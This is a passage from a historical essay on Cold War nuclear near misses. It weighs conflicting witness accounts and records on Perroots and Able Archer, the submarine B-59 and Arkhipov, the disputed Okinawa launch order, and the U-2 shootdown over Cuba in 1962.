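At least one retelling credits Perroots with more foresight than he claimed. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) says he recognized at the time that any American escalation would make matters worse and might even trigger a war. In his memo, he claims to have guessed the cause of the Soviet alert and to have wanted more evidence. He raises the danger of an American alert at the end, as a question he was asking five years later.

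### How alarmed Moscow was

The effect of Perroots's advice depends on how Soviet leaders would have read an American alert. He pointed out that KGB analysts had expected a Western attack to come from the same NATO alert level that the exercise was simulating. If American forces had also gone on a real alert, Soviet leaders could have taken it as confirmation that an attack was coming.

American intelligence agencies disagreed for years about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. Two estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. The 1990 board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. But the officials who answered Perroots's memo for the CIA noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone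 on a similar alert. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which Perroots himself had led until 1989, attributed the Soviet measures mainly to instability in the Kremlin.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, is the main human source for the fear in Moscow. He described urgent orders to look for signs of a surprise attack, but said that he had never believed in the threat himself and suspected an internal political ploy. He knew nothing about the air alert. Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2018) include a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective. The archive concludes that senior figures feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees".

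The alert is well documented, but the State Department's historians write that whether the leadership believed an attack was coming "remains unclear". The courts upheld a refusal to release the original memo, and the department has since deleted the appendix from its online edition, so outside readers have only the transcription.

### What the two cases have in common

Both men used knowledge that was not in the warning data. Petrov had an idea of what an American attack would look like, and Perroots knew that his own side was running a routine exercise. Such knowledge can also mislead. Perroots came to think that Western officers had struggled to imagine how an exercise they considered harmless looked to the Soviets.

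Both officers also had room not to act. Petrov's instructions gave priority to the computer, but he had time to think and could use a telephone. Perroots could tell a commander to wait, and the commander was free to agree. If a rule had required American forces to match every Soviet alert, Perroots's opinion would have been irrelevant.

Petrov held back because he distrusted a new system, while Perroots believed his reports but thought they contained too little evidence to act on. This difference matters for automation because better sensors would have given Petrov less reason for doubt, but might have given Perroots a reason to recommend an alert.

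Their testimony is good evidence of what each man saw, what he thought the rules required and what he told his superiors. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if they had not held back. Petrov was sure that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack, but he wasn't present at the command posts he was speaking about.

### Why such stories mislead

Known near misses are a biased sample, because an alarm that led to nuclear war would have left few people to describe it. Every known alarm is therefore one that somebody or something stopped, however good or bad the checks were.

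The filter also favours stories about individuals. Petrov has a film about him, and Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer associated with a submarine's nuclear torpedo in 1962, is nearly as well known. Few people have heard of the alarm of 13 January 1978. Podvig describes how a commander at a Soviet radar site in the Far East, while showing the system to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer sent a simulated missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated the trajectory of a US missile, used for calibration, as real. Neither alarm started the procedure for a retaliatory launch, and neither made anyone famous. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980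 are better known, but mostly as equipment failures.

Secrecy also distorts the record, and it can hide good judgment as easily as bad. Petrov kept silent for ten years. The public learned of Perroots's memo only in 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained the board's report. Closed files may still hold the names of other officers who stopped an alarm, or who passed one on and were overruled.

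One little-known Soviet case avoids part of this problem because it includes the people who made the wrong decision. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. One centre put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not carry it out.

That is an error rate of roughly 3%, from a single peacetime incident involving an order to raise readiness, not to launch. It can't be applied to a warning officer in a crisis, and the centres may have had the same clues that something was wrong. But unlike the Petrov story, the incident shows how many people received the same false message and how many acted on it.

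## Witness accounts and documents on the submarine B-59

Vasily Arkhipov served at the other end of the nuclear command chain from Petrov, on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy sent the navy to turn back further deliveries. The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In exchange, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey.

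The officers who described the events aboard submarine B-59 on 27 October disagree about when the danger arose and how far the order given by the captain, Valentin Savitsky, got. In the popular story, Savitsky wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo at American warships, but the rules required three officers to agree and only Arkhipov refused. The headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) calls Arkhipov "the reason most people alive today exist". The evidence for the three-officer rule is poor.

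### The hunt

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Soviet Arctic on 1 October to set up a base at Mariel in Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) notes that the American crews hunting the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

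*Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) compares Russian memoirs with American naval records and gives the most careful timeline. A patrol plane sighted B-59 on 25 October, about 350 miles southwest of Bermuda. Early on 27 October, aircraft from the carrier Randolph found it again, and helicopters and three destroyers joined the hunt. A diesel submarine needs air to run the engines that charge its batteries, so it gradually loses power if it cannot come up. By evening B-59 had only emergency lighting, the temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and carbon dioxide.

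The boat was also out of touch with Moscow. It had to raise an antenna at a fixed hour to receive its orders, and off Cuba that hour fell in mid-afternoon. The crews followed the crisis mainly through American radio stations. When they got home, an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

The Americans wanted the submarine to surface and identify itself. Under a procedure the US Navy issued on 24 October, ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and a submarine that heard them should surface heading east. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The captains later said it never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Drent, however, writes that Savitsky had received it over Moscow's submarine broadcast. Drent's source for the broadcast is *October Fury*, by Peter Huchthausen, a retired American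 naval officer.

If Savitsky had the message, he had reason to interpret the explosions as signals, though they may not have felt like signals inside the hull. John Peterson, who was on one of the destroyers, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men below. The ships also used hand grenades. The historian Martin Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, calls these unauthorised, but Drent says the navy routinely used them in exercises with its own submarines and that they were about as powerful as the practice charges.

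B-59 surfaced after dark. The destroyer Cony asked by signal lamp what ship it was, and B-59 answered only "Ship X". Planes then began passing low over the boat with searchlights on.

The Soviet officers also remembered gunfire. Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 shells from automatic cannon in his one known public statement, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. Drent doubts that carrier planes strafed the boat's wake, because that type of plane carried no machine guns and the pilots did not report any firing. Sherwin, who served in an American anti-submarine squadron at the time, can easily believe that a crew fired.

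The submariners may instead have mistaken photographic flashes for gunfire. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the Cony, remembered a different type of plane dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs, according to the British magazine Peace News, which cites Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, *Nuclear Folly*. A searchlight had just blinded the men, so they could easily have made this mistake. That would explain why the reports mention no shooting, but it fits badly with Arkhipov's count of shells.

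### Five accounts of the danger

The best-known account is by Vadim Orlov, who was then 25 and led a team of nine radio interceptors on B-59. He told his story to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who published it in a newspaper article in 1995 and at greater length in a book in 2002. The English translation is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*.

In Orlov's account, the danger arose while the submarine was underwater. An explosion stronger than the others shook the boat, and Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, lost his temper. He summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and told him to assemble it for battle. He shouted that war might already have started above them and that "we will die, but we will sink them all". He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

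Orlov does not report what either man advised. Nobody in his account votes or refuses an order. Orlov had been plotting the American ships with the navigator, so he was probably close enough to hear the captain, but he does not say where he was at the time.

Arkhipov gave his own version at a conference in Moscow in October 1997, about a year before he died. He had been chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade, and he was standing with Savitsky on the conning tower, the raised structure where officers keep watch when a submarine is on the surface, so he is the best witness to what happened there. But he had strong reasons to say little. He regarded the 1995 article as part of a campaign to disgrace the Soviet armed forces, and the National Security Archive (2022) thinks he was presenting the official story. He used the word "nuclear" only when quoting the article's headline.

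Arkhipov describes a danger on the surface. He says that after the first burst of fire, the captain, Savitsky, could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the boat or past it. By his account, the searchlights had blinded Savitsky so badly that he could not give orders, and by the time his sight returned, it was clear that the fire was passing alongside. Arkhipov claims no credit for the outcome and doesn't mention any order about a nuclear torpedo, on the surface or underwater.

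Ryurik Ketov commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, so his account of B-59 is secondhand. In 2012 he told Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the Archive, that Savitsky had thought the war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer with bulky equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. According to Ketov, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

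Two other B-59 officers later published recollections: Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of the torpedo units, and Viktor Mikhailov, who headed the navigation group. Neither was on the tower. According to Peace News, which summarises their accounts from Plokhy's book, both men confirm Orlov's claim that Savitsky gave a nuclear order underwater and then changed his mind. They also describe a second order, given after the boat had surfaced and the plane had made its pass. In Leonenko's account, Savitsky did get down to the control room, where he ordered the torpedo readied against the Cony. The signals officer got stuck coming down after him. Meanwhile, Arkhipov saw the Cony flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour and shouted down to stop.

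Ketov and Leonenko both describe a jam in the stairway but disagree about who was on which side of it. If the signals officer was in Savitsky's way, the order went no further than the tower, but if he was behind Savitsky, the crew may have begun to carry it out. The Peace News account ends with the crew closing the torpedo tube doors. Unlike Ketov, Leonenko was aboard B-59. His version also has some support from the American side, since Slaughter was operating the Cony's lamp.

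Orlov, Ketov, Leonenko and Mikhailov agree less than the National Security Archive suggests when it cites all four as confirming that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo. Orlov's printed account includes no emergency dive from the surface, and it places Savitsky's call for the nuclear torpedo before the submarine surfaced.

The witnesses are also not independent. Orlov's story was in the Russian press from 1995, and men from the same brigade had decades to discuss what happened, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Drent warns that Mozgovoi's and Huchthausen's books both contain far-fetched elements. He attributes these partly to *vranyo*, a Russian tradition of telling tall stories, and partly to the books' reliance on other people's forty-year-old memories. Savitsky died before Mozgovoi began his book.

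Documents from the time don't resolve this. In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report to prepare for a debriefing in Moscow, and the Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote it. In it they complain at length about the American forces but don't mention any incident on B-59. The Archive concludes that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret, but they would have written the same report if nothing worth hiding had happened. The American ships' logs record the signalling charges and the surfacing, but nobody on those ships could see inside the submarine.

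### What the captains' orders allowed

The written orders seem to have been strict. Arkhipov quoted point 8 of the captain's battle instructions, which allowed the use of conventional weapons if the navy's commander-in-chief ordered it or the submarine came under armed attack. The passage he quoted doesn't cover nuclear weapons. According to Mozgovoi's book, as reported by Isachenkov (2002) in *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, only a direct order from the defence minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo.

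Ketov remembered a looser spoken order. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Stricker, 2023) quotes his recollection that Vice Admiral Rassokha told the captains to write down three cases for using the weapons: an attack that holed the hull below the waterline, gunfire that holed it when the boat had surfaced, and an order from Moscow. Rassokha then suggested that they use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. That amounts to predelegation, because the first two cases leave the decision to the captain.

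Huchthausen's book contains both versions. In a dialogue he imagined, senior officers give permission to fire if the Americans attack, and later in the book a captain opens secret written instructions that match Mozgovoi's rule. Drent finds the permissive version less credible. But Ketov was recalling a briefing he said he attended, and a strict written rule could have coexisted with reckless spoken advice.

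Savitsky would have broken the written rule by firing the nuclear torpedo, since he had no order from the minister. He would apparently have broken Rassokha's rule as well, because none of the five accounts describes a hole in the hull. But he could use the other 21 torpedoes if he judged that the boat was under armed attack, and Arkhipov told his audience that everything depended on whether the aircraft fire counted as an armed attack.

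There was also a physical control, in that a special officer travelled with each nuclear torpedo. Stricker writes that this officer slept beside the weapon, that it was not fully ready for combat, and that he alone carried the keys needed to load it. Stricker's account of the day itself is careless. He dates the encounter to 29 October and attributes part of Savitsky's outburst to a political officer called Valentin Grigorievich, which is Savitsky's own first name and patronymic. But Drent also mentions the special officers, and in Orlov's account Savitsky summoned one to assemble the weapon.

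If Stricker is right about the keys, the torpedo officer could withhold the weapon, at least until somebody took the keys from him. That would have been a stronger power than Arkhipov's, which was to argue with the captain. Orlov does not report how the torpedo officer answered Savitsky, and in Ketov's version the order never reached him, so nobody knows whether he would have refused.

### The rule that three officers had to agree

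Peace News states as fact that Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov, but cites no order that required it. Savranskaya has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order. No version of the orders described above contains such a requirement, whether the instruction Arkhipov quoted, Mozgovoi's account of the defence minister's authority, or Rassokha's three cases.

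A 2010 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear policy, says instead that three officers on B-59 made a "private compact" about using the torpedo, although they were supposed to consult Moscow first. Such an agreement would have been local, and the captain might have felt free to drop it.

The rule may have grown out of Orlov's story, in which Savitsky, Arkhipov and Maslennikov talked before the boat surfaced. Retelling could easily have turned a consultation among three officers into a vote, and then into a regulation. Details can shift in retelling. The blog post, for example, lists the three as the captain, the "Second Captain" and the deputy political officer, as if second captain were a post on the boat. In the translation of Orlov's account, "Second Captain" is a naval rank held by Savitsky, Arkhipov and Orlov.

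No published order supports the claim that B-59 needed the consent of three officers. In some versions of the story, it needed the third only because Arkhipov was aboard, and the captain and political officer were enough on the other boats. If those versions are right, the check existed on one submarine out of four.

Arkhipov's authority over Savitsky is also uncertain. Stricker and Peace News describe Arkhipov as commander of the flotilla, but he signed his 1997 statement as its former chief of staff, and Drent says the brigade had its own commander, who also sailed. Drent describes Arkhipov as sharing command of B-59 with its captain. A captain could not easily ignore an officer in that position, even if no rule gave that officer a veto.

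### Competing readings

Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet captains to consider using nuclear weapons on more than one occasion. Mozgovoi, however, told Isachenkov that, based on his interviews, Savitsky was the only one of the four captains who considered using a weapon without authorisation, and that it was hard to blame him given the conditions on board.

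The National Security Archive argued in 2022, based partly on Savranskaya's interview with Ketov, that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo and that Arkhipov helped to stop him. It treats Arkhipov's 1997 talk as implicit confirmation. The talk supports the claim that a sudden dive could have been disastrous. But Arkhipov also said in it that the captain couldn't give any orders, which contradicts Ketov's account that Savitsky ordered a dive. Arkhipov was trying to protect the navy's reputation, so his omissions are weak evidence either way.

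The strongest claim came from Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, who said in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world". According to Peace News, Blanton had found that Arkhipov did not deny Orlov's story when it first came out. But in the 1997 talk, which the Archive published in English in 2022, Arkhipov denounced the article that told the story and then gave a different account of the danger, though he did not explicitly deny that Savitsky had given a nuclear order.

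Sherwin argues that B-59 would have fired without Arkhipov's intervention, and that this would have guaranteed a nuclear response. Neither claim is certain. An officer still had to prepare the torpedo and might have hesitated. In Mozgovoi's account, Savitsky regained control of himself. Arkhipov supposedly helped persuade him to surface, but the batteries were nearly flat and the boat could not have stayed down much longer anyway. No one knows how Kennedy would have responded to the loss of a ship to a nuclear torpedo.

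Drent is the most sceptical of these writers, but he accepts that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared. He says Savitsky changed his mind after talking with Arkhipov, and credits prudent commanders on both sides with avoiding a catastrophe.

Savitsky therefore probably gave an order underwater. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov were all aboard and report it, though they may have influenced one another. The surface order has less support, because Orlov doesn't mention it and Arkhipov's talk is hard to reconcile with it. It is plausible that Arkhipov restrained Savitsky, but Orlov reports only that Savitsky consulted him, and the detailed story of Arkhipov calling the captain back comes from men who were not on the tower. Orlov is the only source for the exact words of Savitsky's outburst.

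Russian files on Operation Kama, the navy's name for the submarine deployment, could settle much of this, but they remain closed. The captains' sealed orders would show whether nuclear use required anyone's consent on board, and whether the rule changed when a staff officer was present. B-59's log and any report by the torpedo officer might show whether an order reached him and when. They might also omit this, if the men who wrote the December report were equally discreet at sea. Marshal Andrei Grechko, then first deputy defence minister, heard the submariners' report in Moscow in January 1963, and a transcript would show what they admitted. The submariners had reason to be careful. According to a passage Stricker quotes, some officers in the Soviet command thought the submarines should have used their weapons rather than let the Americans force them up.

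### Why Arkhipov was there

The brigade was moving to a new base, so the navy had spread its staff officers among the four submarines. Arkhipov was on B-59 for that reason, not to guard the torpedo. Ketov writes that Arkhipov "happened to be on board", and Sherwin bases his argument about luck on this point.

Arkhipov was not aboard the other boats. The Americans brought B-36 and B-130 to the surface in similar conditions, and neither fired. Huchthausen writes that B-130's captain prepared to fire torpedoes when a sailor on an American destroyer trained a gun on him. The restraint of both captains shows that Arkhipov's presence was not always necessary to prevent a torpedo launch.

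In the accounts of what happened after B-59 surfaced, the outcome depends on where a few people were standing. Ketov and Leonenko both say that Savitsky, the captain, left the tower believing he was under attack, and that a signals officer was caught in the stairway. Without Arkhipov, there might have been nobody on the tower to read the American signal and call Savitsky back.

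## The disputed launch order on Okinawa in 1962

In 1962 the United States governed the Japanese island of Okinawa and used it as a nuclear base. John Bordne, a missile mechanic there, says that before dawn on 28 October his crew received an order to launch four nuclear missiles, and that their captain, William Bassett, held back because he suspected a mistake. It was still the afternoon of 27 October where American ships were hunting B-59. The witnesses from B-59 disagree about how far an order got, but on Okinawa it is uncertain whether anyone gave one.

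### Bordne's account

The weapon was the Mace B, a jet-powered cruise missile with a range of about 2,000 km. Its 1.1-megaton warhead was over 75 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Seconds Away From Midnight* (Mitchell, 2012). The plan was for four sites with eight missiles each. Each site had two underground control centres, each controlling four missiles, according to a veterans' web page, *498th Tactical Missile Group* (Mindling, 2006). A crew of seven ran each centre. The page includes a list of Crew 1, supplied by Bordne, with Bassett as launch officer and Bordne as one of five mechanics.

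Bordne's crew began its shift at midnight at Bolo Point, on the island's west coast. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), the first full report of the story, says that the Missile Operations Center at Kadena Air Base radioed a coded order several hours later. According to The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015), Kadena sent a routine daily message with the time, the weather and a string of code, the first part of which normally did not match the crew's. This time the first two parts matched, so Bassett had to open a pouch containing the third. That matched too, so the crew was supposed to launch.

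The alert level and the target list made the crew doubt the order. The alert level, or DEFCON, runs from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. Bordne says they were at DEFCON 2, and a launch order should have come only at DEFCON 1. According to the target list, which the crew read aloud, only one of their four missiles was going to the Soviet Union. Bassett told the men to think it through logically and suspended the launch procedure.

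A lieutenant in charge of another crew decided that Bassett had no authority to stop him and went ahead. Bassett sent two airmen with pistols to shoot anyone who tried to launch. Bordne told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes (*Cold War Missileers Refute Okinawa Near-Launch*, 2015) that he then pointed out to Bassett that the major who sent the order had not sounded upset and might have made a mistake. Bassett asked the major to confirm or cancel the order. Two or three seconds later the major, now very nervous, told the crews to stand down. Bordne also says that his crew later took part in court-martial proceedings against the major.

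### How the story became public

Bordne was telling a version of this story by about 2006. He told George Mindling, who had maintained Mace missiles in Germany and was co-writing a history of them, that the Okinawa sites had received an order to launch. Mindling found nothing to support the claim and left it out of the book. In *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025), a rebuttal he wrote in January 2016, he says the version he first heard did not include the armed airmen.

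The journalist Jon Mitchell interviewed Bordne and two other Okinawa veterans, Bill Horn and Larry Havemann, for a 2012 article that does not mention a launch order. Horn describes waiting underground for the red telephone from Kadena to ring, and Mitchell writes that it "stayed silent". In a 2015 appeal for witnesses, *Help with validating historical events*, Bordne told fellow veterans that the three men had given Mitchell only their unclassified memories, which could explain the omission. He added that the Air Force had since approved his whole unpublished memoir for publication, to his "surprise and bewilderment". The approval does not support his account of the launch order, because officials review memoirs for classified information, not accuracy.

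Masakatsu Ota's report for the Japanese news agency Kyodo followed in March 2015 and cited a second veteran, who confirmed Bordne's account on condition of anonymity. Stars and Stripes later identified and interviewed this man, a member of Bordne's crew and the only witness to corroborate the account. He said that he had been in the power room, had missed what the others were saying, and "never knew" of a launch order until Bordne told him about it six months or a year before the interview.

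Aaron Tovish, a campaigner with the anti-nuclear group Mayors for Peace, read Ota's reporting, met Bordne and exchanged about 50 emails with him. His article appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 25 October 2015, and three days later he moderated a panel on the incident at the United Nations. Tovish acknowledged that the account was "not definitively confirmed", but said he had found Bordne consistently truthful on the matters he could check. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, who was on the panel, found the account credible. The Intercept cited the anonymous veteran's confirmation as support. It also reported that Bordne had recently spoken to two other crew members who remembered the morning perfectly, but the only memory it describes is of the weather as they left the bunker.

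Two former missilemen sent the Bulletin detailed objections. Its editor, John Mecklin, told Stars and Stripes in December that he had not taken them seriously but would publish something if anyone brought him substantive evidence against the account. He also said Tovish and Ota had told him before publication that they could not find missilemen to comment on Bordne's claims. But Ota had already interviewed Horn and Havemann, who both doubted the story, and Horn says he told Ota not to publish it.

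### Details that can be checked

Bordne was familiar with the missiles and the site, and Mindling used his descriptions of them in the book. On Mindling's website, Bordne recalled that whenever a missile was out of action, an F-105 pilot had to sit strapped into an armed aircraft to cover its targets. This is consistent with *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012), which reports that Pacific Command loaded its alert aircraft with nuclear weapons on 22 October. These details support Bordne's claim to have been there, but they are not evidence for or against his claim that a launch order came.

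He is probably wrong about the alert level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3 on 22 October, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response*. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2 two days later, but Mindling found no record that the Air Force's Pacific command did the same. The error does little to weaken the story, since Havemann also remembered DEFCON 2 and a launch order would have looked even stranger at DEFCON 3. Mindling's better objection is that Mace missiles were always on quick-reaction alert and the DEFCON level had no bearing on whether they could launch. If Mindling is right, Bassett could have found the mismatch odd, but no rule required him to stop.

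Bordne says the order went to all four sites. Havemann told Mitchell in 2012, before the controversy began, that he spent the crisis at the Onna site, which was still incomplete. His crew would have had to improvise by loading the warheads and covering the launch doors with tarpaulins. The Intercept's figure of 32 missiles is too high because it requires four finished sites. Kadena could still have sent the message to all four sites.

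The list of targets is the weakest detail. Dave Cooper, who served on another Okinawa launch crew, says Bordne could not have known the targets. Carlo Croce, a launch officer on the island in 1965 and 1966, told Mindling that only the planners knew them and that the crews received the coordinates as settings for the missile. In 2012 Bordne asked Mitchell to "just say" that the missiles were preprogrammed and the crew did not know the destinations. Bordne has therefore given two conflicting accounts, though his wording suggests that he may have been protecting a secret.

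One Soviet target out of four is plausible, because Vladivostok was almost the only part of the Soviet Union that a Mace on Okinawa might have reached, but anyone who knew the missile's range could have worked that out. The targets were a poor reason to doubt the order, because the American war plan at the time treated China and the Soviet Union as a single enemy, and a genuine order would have sent missiles to both. The crew may not have known this.

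Croce also says that the crews had no pouches or launch keys, but he arrived more than two years after the crisis, which weakens his objection. Horn, who rejects Bordne's story, told Mitchell about a sealed canvas bag of countdown instructions and a launch sequence of three commands. Joe Perkins, the director of a missile veterans' association, doesn't believe the story either, but in emails published as *Okinawa near nuclear launch* (Perkins and Tritten, 2015), he remembered two pouches and two keys on the older launch systems he worked with. How the order arrived is less clear. Horn expected it by telephone, and Croce says that crews never received codes in the middle of a shift.

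Mindling calls the episode with the armed airmen preposterous, because the Air Force would have treated any attempt to block a real launch order as enemy action. But that argument is about the rules, and Bordne claims that Bassett was prepared to break them. The layout of the sites fits Bordne's account of the episode, since a second crew with four missiles of its own would have been in the neighbouring control centre.

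Another of Bordne's claims is more clearly wrong. In his 2015 appeal he wrote that briefings before his shifts had mentioned sabotage at three Mace B sites. Mindling, who served at the German base he thinks Bordne meant, says that it had only two such sites, that neither was operational until 1964, and that documents traced the supposed sabotage to a contractor's error. Bordne says he heard the claim at a briefing, so the mistake may not have been his. But Tovish's defence of the story depends on Bordne's reliability in matters that can be checked, such as this one.

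### The missing witnesses

In the version Bordne gave Stars and Stripes, at least four crews received the order. About 28 crewmen would have known about it in that version, along with the staff at Kadena and everyone involved in a court martial. Six airmen who served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis told the newspaper they disputed his account. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, was on a team that reviewed the launch crews' work. He remembered a briefing and three alerts on 28 October, but no near-launch, and said his team would have been "neck-deep" in any investigation. The Air Force said its historians had looked into the claim and found no record of it.

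None of these men is known to have been in Bassett's control centre that night, so they can mainly say that they would have heard about it if it had happened. A rough calculation with an invented figure shows how much weight that deserves. If each of the other 27 men had a 10% chance of telling the story publicly in the next 53 years, independently of the rest, the chance that none of them would is about 6%. But their decisions might not have been independent. If the Air Force had ordered all of them to keep quiet, their silence would be much less surprising.

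Bordne says he is the only one with clearance to discuss the incident, and that the veterans who dispute it are either lying about having been on duty or jealous of his clearance. Secrecy is a poor explanation for their denials, because they talk openly about the missiles and say the launch order never happened, rather than declining to comment. Ota replied that he had found "no objective counter-evidence" that could override Bordne's testimony. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because an event that did not happen seldom leaves evidence that it didn't.

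Mindling accepts that something unusual may have happened on Bordne's shift, but thinks fading memory has exaggerated it. Havemann suggested that the crew could have misinterpreted a message. A misread code could have frightened one crew for a few minutes without anyone at the other sites hearing of it. This is only a guess, but it fits the evidence better than a valid order to four sites, followed by a court martial that no other known witness remembers.

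### Records that could settle it

A historian at Kadena once wrote on Mindling's website that he had the missile group's official histories for all of 1961 to 1969, so a history covering the crisis exists. The National Security Archive has asked the Air Force for it and for the records of any court martial of a major in the group. Archive analyst William Burr said in 2015 that the reply could take up to eight years. Scott Sagan told Stars and Stripes that a mention of the incident in the unit's history would be strong confirmation, but that its absence would not be strong evidence against the story, because the military sometimes covers up embarrassing events.

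The court martial is a better test of Bordne's account because a trial leaves records of the charges, testimony and verdict, which are harder to lose than a paragraph in a unit history. If a complete search found no such case, the account would lose its most checkable claim, although Bordne may have been describing a lesser inquiry. Kadena's message log for that morning would be the most direct evidence, if it survives.

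Other records would settle two smaller points. The first volume of Pacific Command's history for 1962, which the Nautilus Institute lists as unclassified, is the obvious place to look for the alert level. Mindling also wants to know whether the Okinawa warheads already had permissive action links, coded locks that would have meant the crew needed a further code to arm them. He says the Air Force had fitted these locks to its weapons in Europe more than a month before the crisis.

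### How much one witness can support

The design of the system already implies that a valid code can carry a mistaken order, and Bordne's account adds little to this even if it is entirely true. The account cannot show how often launch officers would catch such a mistake. Bordne says that at least four crews received the order, but he describes the reactions of only two of their launch officers, Bassett, who held back, and the lieutenant, who went ahead.

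The case is also unsafe to count as a near miss. Andrew Bennett, in a chapter on studying nuclear risk, argues that a fuller list of close calls could help establish a lower bound on the danger, since secrecy hides an unknown number of others. That bound is reliable only if every event on the list happened. The lists are short enough for one wrong entry to matter. *"On the Brink"—Really?* (Tertrais 2017), a sceptical review of such cases, covers 12 technical incidents, for example. If the Okinawa order was never given, counting it would wrongly add a mistaken launch order to the record of danger and a successful refusal to the record of human restraint.

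Petrov's alarm and the hunt for B-59 are both supported by sources independent of the main witness. A Soviet general's memoirs describe the investigation of the alarm, and American ships' logs record the submarine surfacing. The Okinawa incident has been covered in a Kyodo report, an article in the Bulletin, a panel at the United Nations and a good deal of other press, but their accounts of the order itself all trace back to John Bordne.

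## Local commanders who escalated on their own initiative

Petrov, Perroots and perhaps Arkhipov used what freedom they had to hold back. On 27 October 1962, while American ships were hunting B-59, two Soviet generals in Cuba used theirs to shoot down an American spy plane. Anyone who cites restraint as evidence for human discretion also has to count escalations like this one against it.

An officer may use force without a fresh order because a superior gave permission in advance, he has lost contact with his superiors, he has misread his orders, or he is knowingly disobeying the rules. These causes often overlap, but they need different remedies, since a better radio, for example, would not stop a general who knows he is disobeying.

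### The U-2 over Cuba

The historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs the shootdown in Air & Space Forces Magazine, largely from Soviet officers' recollections. On the evening of 26 October, General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, told Moscow that his air defences would fire if American aircraft struck his sites. Khrushchev and his defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, approved. The night passed quietly, and at about eight the next morning Pliyev ordered his men to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly.

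An hour later Soviet radar picked up a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. It was photographing the missile sites but not attacking. Regimental commanders pressed for permission to shoot, and a duty officer, Major Nikolai Serovoi, passed their demand to Pliyev's headquarters.

Pliyev had kidney disease and had gone to rest after a sleepless night. His deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, was on duty, and another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, joined him at about ten. Both knew that Pliyev had forbidden anyone to fire at American planes without his direct order. Grechko argued that Washington would have the photographs within hours. He decided to shoot and told Garbuz, "I guess we'll both answer for it." Garbuz agreed. The plane vanished from the radar for a few minutes, but the order stood, and when it reappeared a missile battalion shot it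 down, killing Anderson.

Pliyev had therefore not approved the shot. Plokhy describes him as out of reach but doesn't mention any attempt to wake him, so there is little support for the claim that communications were lost.

Malinovsky told Khrushchev the next morning, in *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), that the U-2 had been shot down to keep its photographs out of American hands. Pliyev's orders did not allow firing for that reason. Malinovsky named no officer in the memorandum and didn't say that anyone had disobeyed. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), he mildly rebuked Pliyev, who had not given the order to fire, telling him "you were too hasty". Two and a half hours later he also forbade Pliyev to send up fighters. Pliyev was already under orders not to use the type of missile that had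 hit the U-2.

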